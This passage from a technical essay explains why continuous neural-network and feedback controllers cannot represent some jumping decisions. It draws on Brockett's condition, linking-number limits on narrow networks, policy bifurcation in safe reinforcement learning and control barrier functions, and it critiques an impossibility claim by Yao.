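Suppose the rule f returns −0.5 radians (full left) when the offset is below zero and 0.5 radians (full right) otherwise. Any continuous function g is then wrong by at least 0.5 radians at some offset. If g(0) is zero or negative, g is wrong by at least 0.5 radians at zero, where the correct angle is 0.5. If g(0) is positive, then by continuity g is also positive at offsets just below zero. The correct angle there is −0.5, so g is wrong by more than 0.5 radians.

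Either way, g is off by at least half the height of the jump at some point. This holds for a jump of any height, and adding units or layers does not lower the bound.

The average error can still be made arbitrarily small. For any rule that divides the cube into a finite number of regions, Cybenko proved that some network is within ε of the correct label everywhere except on a set of volume less than ε. The proof replaces the rule with a continuous function that agrees with it outside a small set and then approximates that function. Pinkus notes that the approximation theorem extends to average errors, including mean squared error, in the same way.

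### The ramp

Two ReLU units are enough to build such an approximation. For a jump of height h, replaced by a ramp of width d, take

g(x) = −h/2 + (h/d) [max(0, x + d/2) − max(0, x − d/2)].

To the left of −d/2, both units are zero, so the output is −h/2. Between −d/2 and d/2, only the first unit is active, and the output rises linearly with slope h/d. To the right of d/2, the second unit cancels any further rise, so the output stays at h/2. The Lipschitz constant is therefore h/d. No continuous function that rises by h over a distance d can have a smaller constant, because a function with constant K changes by at most Kd over that distance.

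How often an input lands on the ramp depends on the distribution of inputs. The table compares two distributions for h = 1 radian. In one, offsets are spread evenly over the two metres in front of the tree. In the other, they follow a normal distribution centred on the tree with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, as they might if the tree is in line with the middle of the lane and the car keeps close to the middle.

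| Ramp width | Lipschitz constant (rad/m) | On the ramp, even spread | On the ramp, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 | 5% | 68% |
| 1 cm | 100 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 1 mm | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.8% |

For the one-centimetre ramp and the even spread, the mean error is hd/8, or 0.00125 radians. All of the error falls on the offsets where the car steers too weakly to avoid the tree, but a developer who looked only at the mean would think the network excellent. A car whose offset lands on the ramp does not always crash, because the closed loop may still carry it to one side in time.

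A designer can choose which side of a boundary the ramp is on. Cybenko describes a function that equals 1 on a closed region D and falls to 0 at a distance ε outside it. If a network stays within 1/2 of this function, thresholding its output at 1/2 correctly classifies every point of D and every point at least ε away from D. Any mistakes are in the strip just outside D, so if D is the set of states where a robot must stop, the mistakes are unnecessary stops.

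### Inputs separated by a gap

The ramp does no harm if no input lands on it. Suppose the car's offset is never within 10 centimetres of the centre. A ramp 20 centimetres wide fits into this gap, so the network can be exactly right on every input that occurs with a Lipschitz constant of only 5 radians per metre. In general, if the gap has width G and the actions differ by h, the smallest possible constant is h/G. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the same relation when the gap is small, observing that a classifier must be steep near two very close training points of different classes if it is right on both.

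The idea carries over to many inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) contains a proof that two separated classes always allow a gentle function that tells them apart. If the classes are at least 2r apart, one such function is

f(x) = [distance from x to the nearest "left" input − distance from x to the nearest "right" input] / 2r.

Each distance changes by at most one unit when x moves by one unit, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1/r. The value of f is at least 1 on every "right" input and at most −1 on every "left" input, so its sign stays correct if a disturbance moves the input by less than r.

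A network can only approximate f, but that is enough. If the inputs lie in a compact set, some network approximates f to within 1/2 on all of them. Its output is then above 1/2 for every "right" input and below −1/2 for every "left" one. A final ramp from −1/2 to 1/2 turns these outputs into exactly full right or full left.

#### When sensor data have a gap

Sensor data have a gap when the measured object can be in only a few separate states. Examples are a limit switch, a lamp that is either red or green, and a part that always lands on one of two faces. Camera images of the lamp vary with distance and glare, but the gap remains as long as no conditions make a red lamp look like a green one.

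Measurements of position, speed and distance rarely have a gap, because these quantities and most sensors' readings of them change continuously.

Any finite set of recorded positions leaves space between the last "left" and the first "right", so training data can suggest a gap that doesn't exist. If 1,000 demonstrations are spaced 2 millimetres apart, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 500 radians per metre can match them all exactly. That match doesn't show how the network behaves in the 2 millimetres where the action changes.

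Even with a real gap, a learning algorithm may not find the right function. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a small disturbance. For any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems where a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists and an algorithm can easily learn one with 100% ordinary accuracy, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. The existence of a robust classifier therefore does not guarantee that training will find one. The proof uses problems constructed for the purpose, so it is not evidence that sensor data behave this way.

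#### A gap in what the task requires

In the yellow-light example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second must go if it is less than 24 metres away and must stop if it is more than 45 metres away. Some cars are between these distances, and a continuous braking command leaves some of them inside the junction.

A network that outputs a score instead of a braking command can use this gap. The target score is −1 up to 24 metres, rises steadily to 1 at 45 metres, and stays there. The car stops if the score is positive and goes otherwise. This target is continuous, with a slope of only about 0.1 per metre, so the approximation theorem applies. An error of less than 1 in the network's score never leads to an unsafe action. A standard network followed by a threshold can therefore represent a safe rule for this task, even though no continuous braking command is always safe.

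### Networks too narrow to separate linked classes

A gap guarantees that a suitable continuous function exists, but a particular network may not be able to compute it. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) studied whether a network with d inputs and at most d units in each layer can separate two classes linked like two rings in a chain.

The *linking number* measures how many times one closed curve winds through another. In a flat drawing of both curves, each place where one crosses the other counts as +1 or −1, depending on which curve is on top and which way each one runs. The linking number is half the sum. Two linked rings in a chain cross twice with the same sign, so their linking number is 1 or −1. If one ring merely lies on top of the other, the signs are opposite and the linking number is 0. The linking number is always an integer, so it cannot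 change gradually and stays the same while the curves bend and stretch, unless one passes through the other.

The theorem concerns *monotone* activation functions, which never change direction from rising to falling or the reverse. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are all monotone. Ren and Lim proved that no network of this width with monotone activations can separate two linked classes perfectly, at any depth. The last step of a classifier divides the space with a flat plane. If a plane lies between two curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side, so their linking number is 0. The network therefore has to change the linking number from 1 to 0, and no layer can do this:

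- An invertible matrix stretches, rotates or reflects the whole space, which can change the sign of the linking number but not its size.
- A matrix that is not invertible flattens the space. Two linked rings pressed flat must touch, so two inputs from different classes receive the same values, and no later layer can tell them apart.
- A rising activation function keeps the order of the values in each coordinate. If one point has a smaller value than another before the activation, it cannot have a larger one afterwards. The layer's effect can therefore be spread out into a gradual movement from x to σ(x), during which no two points meet before the end. If they meet at the end, the classes have merged as in the flattened case. If they do not, the linking number is unchanged. A falling activation is a rising one followed by a reflection.

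In the version with two inputs, one class is the centre of a circle and the other is the circle itself. A network with two units per layer can bend and squash the plane, but it cannot move the centre outside the circle.

*Folding* avoids the theorem's restriction. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate maps the circle of radius 1 onto a quarter-circle, on which |x₁| + |x₂| is at least 1. The centre stays at zero, so the line where this sum equals 1/2 separates it from the quarter-circle. Ren and Lim describe ReLU as only bending, whereas the absolute value folds. A residual network, which adds a block's input to its output, can fold with ReLU units alone, because |x| = x + 2 max(0, −x). Attention layers can also fold, as can GELU and Swish, two activation functions that dip before they rise.

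Adding a third unit of width also solves the problem, because the network can then lift the circle out of the plane, leave the centre behind, and separate the two with a flat surface. Given enough layers, ReLU networks of width d + 1 can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

In an experiment with two thickened, interlocked rings, Ren and Lim trained networks of width 3 from 30 random starts at each of 12 depths. No ReLU network got more than 92.8% of the test points right, while the best GELU networks reached 100% at depths from 5 to 12. In a separate comparison, the best residual networks reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8. The theorem rules out perfect accuracy but does not predict a limit of 93%. For a single pair of linked spheres in five dimensions, the best ReLU network reached 98.6%, because the region where the classes are entangled takes up less of the space.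 ReLU networks were also harder to train as depth increased, and their average accuracy fell from 84.3% with 3 layers to 50.3% with 20.

The theorem has little bearing on a typical small controller, which might have four sensor inputs and 64 units per layer. It matters more where a network passes its data through a narrow layer. Ren and Lim looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after reducing each image to three numbers. Without skip connections, the best non-monotone activation beat the best monotone one by 1.2 percentage points at telling deer from dogs, a pair that often appeared linked. The gap was only 0.1 points for frogs and ships, which rarely appeared linked. Ren and Lim describe this as a correlation, since the images may not be linked in their full 3,072 dimensions.

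### Networks with units that jump

A designer can remove the continuity constraint by using hidden units whose output jumps. A *threshold unit* outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. One hidden layer of these units can represent the left-or-right rule exactly, but not every rule with jumps.

A weighted sum of one layer of threshold units cannot closely approximate a rule on the plane that equals 1 inside a square and 0 outside it. Each unit jumps by the same amount along an entire straight line. If the sum is never wrong by more than e, it must jump by at least 1 − 2e across an edge of the square. The line through that edge continues past the corner, where the rule is 0 on both sides, so the sum can jump by at most 2e there. The jump is the same size in both places, so e must be at least 1/4, however many units the layer has.

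A second layer solves the problem. Four threshold units each fire when the point is on the inner side of one edge, and a fifth unit in the next layer fires only if all four do. An argmax or threshold applied to the network's output performs the same function as this fifth unit.

*Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems*, Sontag's report on research from 1988 to 1991, shows that the number of hidden layers matters for control. Stabilising a system means bringing its state to a target and keeping it there. The system moves in steps, x(t + 1) = P(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u is the action and P is smooth. Sontag assumed that a linear rule stabilises the system near the target and that some sequence of actions leads to the target from every starting state. For every such system and every compact set of starting states, a controller with two hidden layers of threshold units stabilises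 the system from all of those states. For some of these systems, no controller with one hidden layer does. This is also true with tanh units.

In the journal version, *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets*, Sontag (1992) stresses that the difference between one and two hidden layers comes from the type of problem, not from numerical accuracy or the number of units. A controller has to solve an *inverse* problem, which means finding an action that produces a given outcome. Several actions may produce the same outcome, and the choice between them may have to jump along a curve that stops partway or closes on itself, like the edge of the square. One of Sontag's examples is a four-joint robot arm that moves in a plane. Given the target position of the tip and the angles of the first two joints, which are subject to unmeasured disturbances, the controller must find angles for the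 last two that put the tip on target. For a particular choice of link lengths and joint limits, two hidden layers can solve this problem and one cannot.

A single-layer controller may fail even if its approximation is good on average. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, describe how the approximation might be bad only in a thin band around the target, but the controller pushes the state outwards everywhere on that band. Every path to the target from outside crosses the band, so the state never reaches the target from outside. A band of small area can therefore cause failure from a large set of starting states, which is a serious weakness of average error as a measure of a controller. Sontag's earlier examples include systems where the state can cycle forever under every one-layer controller.

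Sontag and Sussmann also suggest that one-layer controllers still did well in experiments because most of those experiments used systems that have a continuous stabilising rule, where the obstacle does not arise.

### Random actions drawn through a continuous map

Many robot policies sample an action by drawing a vector z from a standard normal distribution and passing it, with the observation, through a network g. For a fixed observation, the action is g(z). Suppose the demonstrators steered 0.5 radians left half the time and 0.5 radians right the other half. The possible values of z form a connected set, so a continuous g that produces both angles must also produce every angle in between.

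The Lipschitz constant determines how often the action lies strictly between the two angles. Let g(z) be 10z, cut off at −0.5 and 0.5. The action is then between the angles when z is between −0.05 and 0.05, which happens in 4% of draws. With a slope of 100, it happens in 0.4%.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that every such map has this problem. Let D be the distance between two separate sets of actions, each with probability 1/2, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of g. The total variation distance between the network's distribution and the correct one is at least Φ(D/(2K)) − 1/2, where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. For D = 1 and K = 10, the bound is 2%. The bound is above zero for every finite K, and giving the network more random numbers (a larger z) does not lower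 it.

If the two groups of actions are bell-shaped rather than fully separate, an exact match is possible, but the network may have to be extremely steep. For two equally likely groups with standard deviation s and centres a distance m apart, Salmona and colleagues showed that K must be at least s·exp(m²/8s²). With the centres 1 radian apart, this minimum is about 4.6 for s = 0.2 and about 27,000 for s = 0.1. An approximate match needs a much smaller K, but developers often limit K to keep training stable, which makes the match worse.

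*Diffusion models*, which turn noise into an action through many small steps, mostly avoid this problem. The stretching from each step multiplies, so fifty steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.2 can together stretch them by a factor of about 9,100. In experiments on one-dimensional data and images, Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models could reproduce separate groups while their networks kept a fairly small Lipschitz constant. The whole chain of steps is still a continuous map, so it must put some probability between two fully separate groups, though perhaps too little to notice.

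Mixture policies avoid the problem by drawing the side first, as a discrete random choice, and then the angle for that side. The action is then no longer a continuous function of normally distributed noise.

### The claim that every useful network must fail

Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim, in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, that any network flexible enough to be useful must have catastrophic failures almost everywhere in its input space, and that no training method can remove them. If this were right, the width of a ramp or the size of a gap would hardly matter, but none of the argument's three main premises supports the conclusion.

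Yao takes one premise from singularity theory, citing a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney as showing that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. Whitney showed that typical smooth maps from a plane to a plane have only two kinds of singularity, folds along curves and cusps at isolated points. "Dense" describes how common such maps are among all smooth maps, not how much of the plane their singular points fill. A singularity of this kind is not a failure, since even the function x² has one at zero, where it is flat and changes most slowly.

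A ReLU network is continuous, so where a unit switches on or off, the network's slope changes but its output does not jump. This contradicts another premise, that these places are catastrophic boundaries. For example, the average of a million units max(0, x − θ), each with a different θ, has a million corners, but its slope is never more than 1, so moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. The Lipschitz constant sets this limit, regardless of the number of units.

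The formulas have the same fault. Yao bounds the share of safe inputs from above by a multiple of exp(−αC/δ^d), where C is the size of the network, d the number of inputs, δ the size of the disturbance and α a positive constant. An input that is safe against large disturbances is also safe against small ones, so the share of safe inputs cannot fall as δ shrinks, yet this bound falls to zero. In a worked example, Yao calculates that the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, far less than a single unit, so every network fails the test and it cannot distinguish dangerous controllers from harmless ones.

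*Adversarial examples*, inputs that a network misclassifies after a tiny change, show that many trained networks are steep near their data. Yao's remaining premise is that they also prove real tasks require unstable functions. This doesn't follow, because a fully accurate function that changes gradually exists whenever the classes have a gap between them. The theorem about robust accuracy supports a weaker version of the premise, since for some problems no algorithm can learn that gradual function from the available data.

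The argument also assumes that what is true of a whole family of functions is true of each member. A family that can approximate every continuous function includes some wild ones, but the particular network a user deploys need not be one of them. Polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on an interval, and they include the steering rule 0.5x, which is not wild at all. Yao accepts that networks are useful in practice, and explains that their failures are often latent because random inputs from ordinary data seldom trigger them.

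The proof about jumps shows only that if the correct action jumps, inputs occur on both sides of the jump with no gap, and the controller's output is continuous, then some inputs produce an action in between. How much harm this does depends on the task. A car that must steer left or right around a tree will hit it if it steers halfway between, but a heater can run halfway between two settings without harm.

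## When safe control requires a discontinuous controller

For some control tasks, every continuous controller fails from at least one starting state, however steep its response. Most of the theory about such tasks concerns stabilising a system at a target, which also requires a system that starts close to the target to stay close on the way. Getting past an obstacle, avoiding unsafe states and arriving by a deadline are related tasks, but a continuous controller that succeeds at one of them may fail at another.

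### Brockett's condition

Suppose the state x of a system changes at velocity f(x, u), where u is the action, and the target is x = 0. If x is a single number, a stabilising controller must make the velocity positive just to the left of zero and negative just to the right. If the velocity is also continuous, it takes every value in between, so the system must be capable of every sufficiently small velocity in both directions.

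In 1983 the control theorist Roger Brockett proved the same for any number of dimensions. If a continuous controller stabilises a target, then the velocities f(x, u) available over all states and actions must include every sufficiently small vector. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* outlines the proof. Every stable closed loop has a *Lyapunov function*, a bowl-shaped function of the state that is lowest at the target and decreases along every path. On the rim of a small bowl, the velocity points inwards, and it still does after subtracting the same small vector p from the velocity at every state. A fixed-point theorem then shows that the altered velocity is zero at some state inside the bowl, so the original velocity there is p. Since p could be any sufficiently small vector, the available velocities must include them all.

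The condition depends only on the system, so an engineer can check it before designing a controller. Brockett applied it to the *nonholonomic integrator*, which has three state variables (x, y and z) and two controls (u and v):

- x changes at a rate u
- y changes at a rate v
- z changes at a rate yu − xv

The controller cannot change z alone, because keeping x and y still requires setting u and v to zero, which also stops z. It therefore cannot produce the velocity (0, 0, ε) for any non-zero ε, so no continuous controller can stabilise the system at any point.

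The system can nevertheless get from any state to any other. If x and y go once round a closed loop of area A, z falls by 2A for an anticlockwise loop and rises by 2A for a clockwise one. One anticlockwise loop of area 1/2 from (0, 0, 1) leads to the origin. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, recount that before Brockett's paper, researchers often conjectured that a reasonable form of controllability guarantees a stabilising controller; this system is a counterexample.

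Sontag shows that a change of variables turns the equations of a shopping cart, whose back wheels cannot slide sideways, into those of the integrator, so the integrator is also less artificial than it looks. If the cart is one metre to the side of its target and already faces the right way, it must first turn either clockwise or anticlockwise. Sontag calls such constraints "virtual obstacles" because they force a choice of direction even on an empty floor.

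A system can meet Brockett's condition and still have no continuous stabilising controller. In one of Sontag's examples, the state is a point in the plane, written as a complex number z, that moves with velocity z²u, where the control u is a real number. This system can produce every small velocity, because every complex number has a square root. On the horizontal axis, a positive u moves the point right and a negative u moves it left, so to approach the target at zero, u must be negative at z = 1 and positive at z = −1. If u is continuous, it must therefore be zero somewhere on any path that joins these two points and avoids the target, and a point that starts there never moves.

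### One target on a circle or behind an obstacle

Brockett's condition concerns what happens close to the target. A continuous controller may also fail because of the shape of the whole state space.

Suppose a turntable has to return to 0° from any angle. Near 0°, it must turn clockwise from one side and anticlockwise from the other. If its velocity depends continuously on its angle, the velocity must also be zero somewhere on the far side of the circle, and a turntable that starts there stays there. A designer can move this second resting point but can't remove it while keeping the controller continuous. For example, a controller that turns the turntable at −sin θ radians per second, where θ is the angle, has its second resting point at 180°.

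Belabbas and Ko (2024), in *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization*, explain that if a continuous controller brings every starting state to one target, the motion itself gradually shrinks the whole state space to a point. The state space must therefore be *contractible*, meaning that it can be shrunk this way within itself. Circles, spheres and the set of all orientations of a satellite are not contractible.

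A floor with a pillar in it is not contractible, because a loop around the pillar cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. Sontag illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. If the dog's direction depends only on its position, then at some position that direction must switch abruptly from going round one side to going round the other.

### Which kinds of feedback escape

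A continuous controller can overcome Brockett's obstruction if it depends on time as well as the state. Sontag describes Jean-Michel Coron's theorem to this effect for systems that, like the integrator, stand still when all their controls are zero. For instance, the controller could drive x and y around repeated loops whose area is proportional to z, so the loops would shrink to nothing as z approached zero.

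Giving the controller a clock does not help with the turntable. At any fixed time, the turntable's angle depends continuously on its starting angle. As the starting angle goes once round the circle, the later angle must also make one net turn, because the net number of turns is a whole number and cannot change gradually over time. If every start had arrived near 0° by then, the later angle would make no net turn, so some starts must still be elsewhere. Belabbas and Ko prove that continuous memory does not help either. Even if the designer chooses what the controller stores and how the stored values change, continuous feedback can bring every start to one target only if the system's own state space is contractible.

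Discontinuous feedback can overcome both obstructions, but whether it does depends on how motion is defined at the jump. One standard definition, due to the mathematician Aleksei Filippov, lets the state move at any weighted average of the velocities on the two sides. This describes the limit in which a controller switches faster and faster between them. For the turntable, the averages of clockwise and anticlockwise motion include standing still, so it can get stuck again. Sontag reports that Brockett's condition also applies under this definition.

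*On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability* (Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson, 2026) examines a milder case, where the controller may jump only at the target. Suppose a point can move in any direction but always at speed 1. It fails Brockett's condition because it cannot move slowly, but it can head straight for the target and arrive in finite time. The paper proves that for such a controller to exist, the system must be able to move in every direction near the target, though not necessarily at every small speed. The nonholonomic integrator fails this test too, because it cannot move purely in the z direction.

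A controller avoids the averaging if it measures the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement. Clarke, Ledyaev, Subbotin and Sontag proved that such a controller can stabilise a system if and only if, from every starting state, some sequence of actions leads to the target without a large detour. The controller must measure the state often enough, especially near the target. *Hybrid* controllers, which combine continuous control with a stored choice that switches between a few values, can also solve both problems.

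| Feedback | Nonholonomic integrator | Every start on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous function of the state | Fails | Fails |
| Continuous, with a clock or continuous memory | Can work | Fails |
| Jumps, with velocities averaged at the jump | Fails | Fails |
| Jumps, with each action held until the next measurement | Can work | Can work |
| Stored choice that switches | Can work | Can work |

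The table covers only the case of exact measurements. According to *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization*, small measurement errors can make a discontinuous controller chatter at the boundary.

### Saddle points and "almost every start"

A designer can also keep the controller continuous and accept that the robot will fail from a few starting positions. Koditschek (1987), in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, studied how few there can be. A *potential function* gives each position on the floor a height, lowest at the goal and high along every wall, and the robot always moves downhill. The robot may get stuck if there is a second valley. Koditschek argued that a suitable function with only one valley exists for a bounded floor with any fixed obstacles, and constructed such functions for some round floors with round obstacles.

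A single valley still leaves other places where the ground is level. Their number depends on the *Euler characteristic*, which one finds by dividing a surface into pieces and calculating points − edges + faces. A disk needs one point and one edge for its rim and one face for its inside, so its Euler characteristic is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Each hole lowers this by one, so a round room with n pillars has an Euler characteristic of 1 − n. If every wall is uphill and the level places are ordinary valleys, peaks and saddles, then

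valleys − saddles + peaks = 1 − n.

With one valley and no peaks, there must be exactly n saddles, one for each pillar. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where the ground rises in two opposite directions and falls in the other two. A saddle typically lies behind each pillar as seen from the goal, where the routes around its left and right are equally good.

A robot that starts exactly on the line leading down to a saddle stops at the saddle, while one that starts on either side goes round the pillar. The line has no area, so a start chosen uniformly at random from the floor has zero probability of lying on it. Engineers therefore say that the controller works from *almost every start*. A discontinuous controller can use the same line as the boundary where its output jumps. *Topological Necessary Conditions for Control Dynamics* (2022) describes discontinuous controllers as an easy solution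 for many systems that continuous ones cannot stabilise, and notes that the jump usually occurs only on a thin set of states.

A guarantee that a controller works from almost every start does not limit how long it takes. The turntable that turns at −sin θ radians per second reaches 0° from every start except 180°, but it takes 9.5 seconds to get within 1° of the target from 179°, and 14.1 seconds from 179.99°. If it must be within 1° after ten seconds, about one start in 300 fails. With 15 seconds, about one in 45,000 fails. Any deadline turns the single bad start into an interval of bad starts, as in Lamport's argument about the donkey.

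### The policy bifurcation theorems

Zou and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learning problems in which the policy must stay safe and reach a goal region by a fixed time T. They use the term *policy bifurcation* for when a policy's action has to change abruptly as the state varies. Their two theorems depend on whether a set of states is contractible, which they define as every loop in the set being able to shrink to a point without leaving the safe states. This is weaker than the usual definition, which requires the whole set to shrink to a point.

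Their infeasibility theorem shows that the following six conditions cannot all hold:

1. The policy is Lipschitz continuous.
2. The system's velocity is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state and the action.
3. From every start, the system stays safe until time T.
4. From every start, the system is in the goal region at time T.
5. Every loop in the goal region can shrink to a point within the safe states.
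6. The set of starts contains a loop that cannot.

A ring of robots around a pillar, all running the same policy, shows why the conditions cannot all hold. The first two conditions ensure that each robot's later position depends continuously on where it started, so the robots always form an unbroken ring, though it may stretch or move. The ring never touches the pillar, because every robot stays safe. At time T, the whole ring is inside the goal region, where it can shrink to a point without crossing the pillar. Together, the robots' motion and this shrinking would continuously deform the original ring to a point without crossing the pillar. That is impossible for a ring around a pillar, so at least one of the conditions must be false. If the system, starts and goal are fixed, a continuous policy must make a robot hit the pillar or miss the goal from some start.

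The suboptimality theorem applies even if the starts do not surround the obstacle. Suppose the best path from start a passes to the left of a tree and the best path from start b passes to the right. Joining the two paths through the goal region at one end and through the other starts at the other end makes a loop around the tree. Zou and colleagues treat time as an extra dimension, which turns the tree into a pillar, and prove that a safe continuous policy can only produce loops that can be shrunk to a point without crossing the pillar. If the optimal paths form a loop that cannot be shrunk this way, no continuous policy can produce them.

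A continuous policy can still be safe in this case if it sends every car round the same side. In the car model used earlier, the car must be at least one metre from the centre of the tree when it passes. Under an "always right" policy, a car that starts three metres to the left has to move four metres to the right, although it would have passed safely by driving straight on. A car that starts too far to the left cannot cross in two seconds. No continuous policy is then safe for the whole range of starts, even though they do not surround the tree. Lamport's argument about an interval of starts covers this situation, but the infeasibility theorem does not. The vehicle tests by Zou and colleagues, which begin in front of the obstacle, also concern this choice of side, not a ring of starts.

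The theorems cover only loops, so they do not apply to some other cases. Suppose drones start at every point on a sphere surrounding a ball-shaped obstacle. Any loop of starting points can shrink to a point without crossing the ball, so the sixth condition fails. But the sphere as a whole cannot shrink to a point without crossing the ball, and the same argument applied to the sphere rules out a continuous policy.

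The theorems cover policies that depend only on the current state. The ring argument also applies to continuous policies with a clock or continuous memory if every robot starts with the same memory, because the robots' positions still form an unbroken ring at each moment. The argument fails if a stored choice can switch abruptly, because neighbouring robots can then separate and break the ring.

#### The claim to be first

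Zou and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to identify this mechanism, but that claim is too broad for control theory. Sontag's 1999 survey includes the dog and the cat under the heading "Logical Decisions are Often Necessary", and derives the need for a jump from John Milnor's theorem about the shape of the region from which a system converges to a target. In 1987, Koditschek analysed the limits of continuous navigation around obstacles. Kvalheim and Koditschek list research on discontinuous and hybrid controllers for such problems going back to 1992. The shrinking loop appears in Lamport's example of the aeroplane and the balloon.

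Zou and colleagues go beyond these precedents in some ways. They consider a goal region and a fixed deadline, whereas the earlier theorems mostly concern convergence to a single point over unlimited time. They also treat the loss of optimality separately from the loss of safety, and connect both to the networks used in reinforcement learning. Their training method has the network propose several candidate actions with a probability for each, and takes the most probable one, which allows the action to jump. The claim to be first is more plausible if limited to safe reinforcement learning.

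### Conditions for control barrier functions

Some controllers only have to keep the system safe. A *control barrier function* h is zero or positive on the safe states and negative elsewhere. At every safe state, some action must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the distance to the wall in metres and α(h) could equal h. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, at up to 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away, and not at all once it reaches the wall. Engineers use such functions in safety filters, which correct unsafe actions proposed by another controller.

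Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's condition from a target point to more general sets, and used the extension to derive a necessary condition for safety. They knew of no closely related earlier safety result. In *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, de Sa and Ames (2026) credit them with the safety condition and give a simpler derivation for barrier functions. This derivation also covers some cases that the original result excluded, such as controllers that only keep the system from leaving the safe set and need not push it inwards.

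The derivation uses the Poincaré–Hopf theorem. Take a bounded safe set that includes its boundary and has a non-zero Euler characteristic. If a continuous velocity field points inwards or along the boundary everywhere on its edge, then the velocity must be zero somewhere in the set. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a controller gives a continuous velocity field that satisfies the barrier condition.
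2. Choose another continuous velocity field Z such that, after subtracting Z, the velocity still points inwards or along the boundary everywhere on the edge.
3. By the theorem, the difference is zero at some safe state.
4. At that state, the controller's action produces exactly the velocity Z. The system must therefore be able to produce Z somewhere in the safe set.

No continuous safe controller exists if there is a suitable vector field Z that the system's velocity cannot match at any state, whatever the action. When the barrier condition applies only on the safe set, Z can be any continuous field that never points inwards at the boundary. When the controller must also push back states just outside the safe set, Z can be any sufficiently small field, as in Brockett's condition, but the state where the velocity matches Z may then lie slightly outside the set.

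#### A thruster that cannot throttle

In one example from de Sa and Ames, a point in the plane must stay within one metre of the centre. It drifts outwards at a speed equal to its distance from the centre, and a thruster adds a velocity of exactly 1 metre per second in any direction. The velocity is therefore x + u, where x is the position and u has length 1. The safe set is a disk, which has Euler characteristic 1. Let Z be the drift x. The thruster would have to be off to produce a velocity of x, which is not allowed, so no continuous controller can keep the point in the disk.

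A continuous controller fails because of how the thrust direction must change between the edge and the centre. On the edge, the thrust is only just strong enough to cancel the drift, so it must point straight at the centre. Its direction therefore makes one full turn as the point goes once around the edge. On a tiny circle around the centre, a continuous controller gives nearly the same thrust everywhere, so the direction makes no full turn. As the path shrinks from the edge to this tiny circle, the number of turns cannot change from one to zero unless the thrust is zero somewhere.

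Jongeneel and colleagues point out that a controller with a single jump, at the centre, solves the problem. From every other position it thrusts straight towards the centre, so a point at distance r moves inwards at 1 − r metres per second. If the thruster had a throttle, the controller would not need a jump, because it could set u to −x, which cancels the drift and holds the point still.

#### Strict and non-strict functions

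A barrier function h is *strict* if, at every safe state, some action keeps the rate of change of h above, not just equal to, −α(h). De Sa and Ames prove that a strict barrier function guarantees a smooth safe controller if the action has no limits and the velocity is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the action. Because the inequality is strict, an action that satisfies it at one state also satisfies it at nearby states. The controller can blend these local actions with weights that change smoothly. The blend is safe because the resulting rate of change of h is a weighted average of rates that are all above −α(h).

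Blending actions that satisfy the same strict barrier condition at the same state always gives an action that satisfies it too, even though blending a left swerve with a right swerve can lead straight into a tree. The argument also works with limits on the actions, as long as any average of permitted actions is permitted. The thruster does not meet this requirement, because the average of full thrust left and full thrust right is no thrust, which is not permitted.

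If a barrier function is not strict, no action satisfies the barrier condition with strict inequality at some states, so there may be no continuous safe controller. Suppose a quantity y must stay at or above zero and changes at a rate xu − |x| − y, where u is the action and x is a constant that can differ from one run to the next. With h = y and α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes xu ≥ |x|. If x is positive, u must be at least 1, and if x is negative, u must be at most −1. At x = 0, every action satisfies the condition with equality. A safe action therefore exists for every x, but the controller has to jump at x = 0. This barrier function is not strict because no action satisfies xu > |x| at x = 0.

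If a system of this form had a strict barrier function, it would also have a smooth safe controller, and the four-step argument would apply to that controller. If the system cannot produce some velocity Z, this can therefore rule out a strict barrier function as well. De Sa and Ames apply this to a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes. The satellite cannot produce a small rotation about the third axis alone, so no strict barrier function exists for any safe set of orientations with a non-zero Euler characteristic, such as the set of all orientations within 10° of a target.

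### Staying safe and arriving on time

The satellite can still stay within 10° of its target by not turning. This controller is continuous and meets the non-strict condition everywhere in the safe set, but it fails the strict condition because it does not push the satellite inwards from the edge.

Kvalheim and Koditschek give the example of a wheeled robot that films an experiment in the middle of a room. It must keep the experiment within its camera's 180-degree view, stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from it, and avoid n obstacles. They define safety to mean that a robot on the edge of the safe set immediately moves into its interior. The safe set has an Euler characteristic of −n, and the robot cannot move sideways, so no continuous controller is safe if there is at least one obstacle. If the robot only has to avoid leaving the safe set, a continuous controller can keep it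 parked.

A robot that has to keep moving may still have a continuous safe controller. In a round room with one pillar, it can circle the pillar forever. The Euler characteristic of this floor is zero, so the Poincaré–Hopf theorem does not imply that the robot must stop somewhere. But no continuous controller can bring the robot to a single goal from every starting point in the room.

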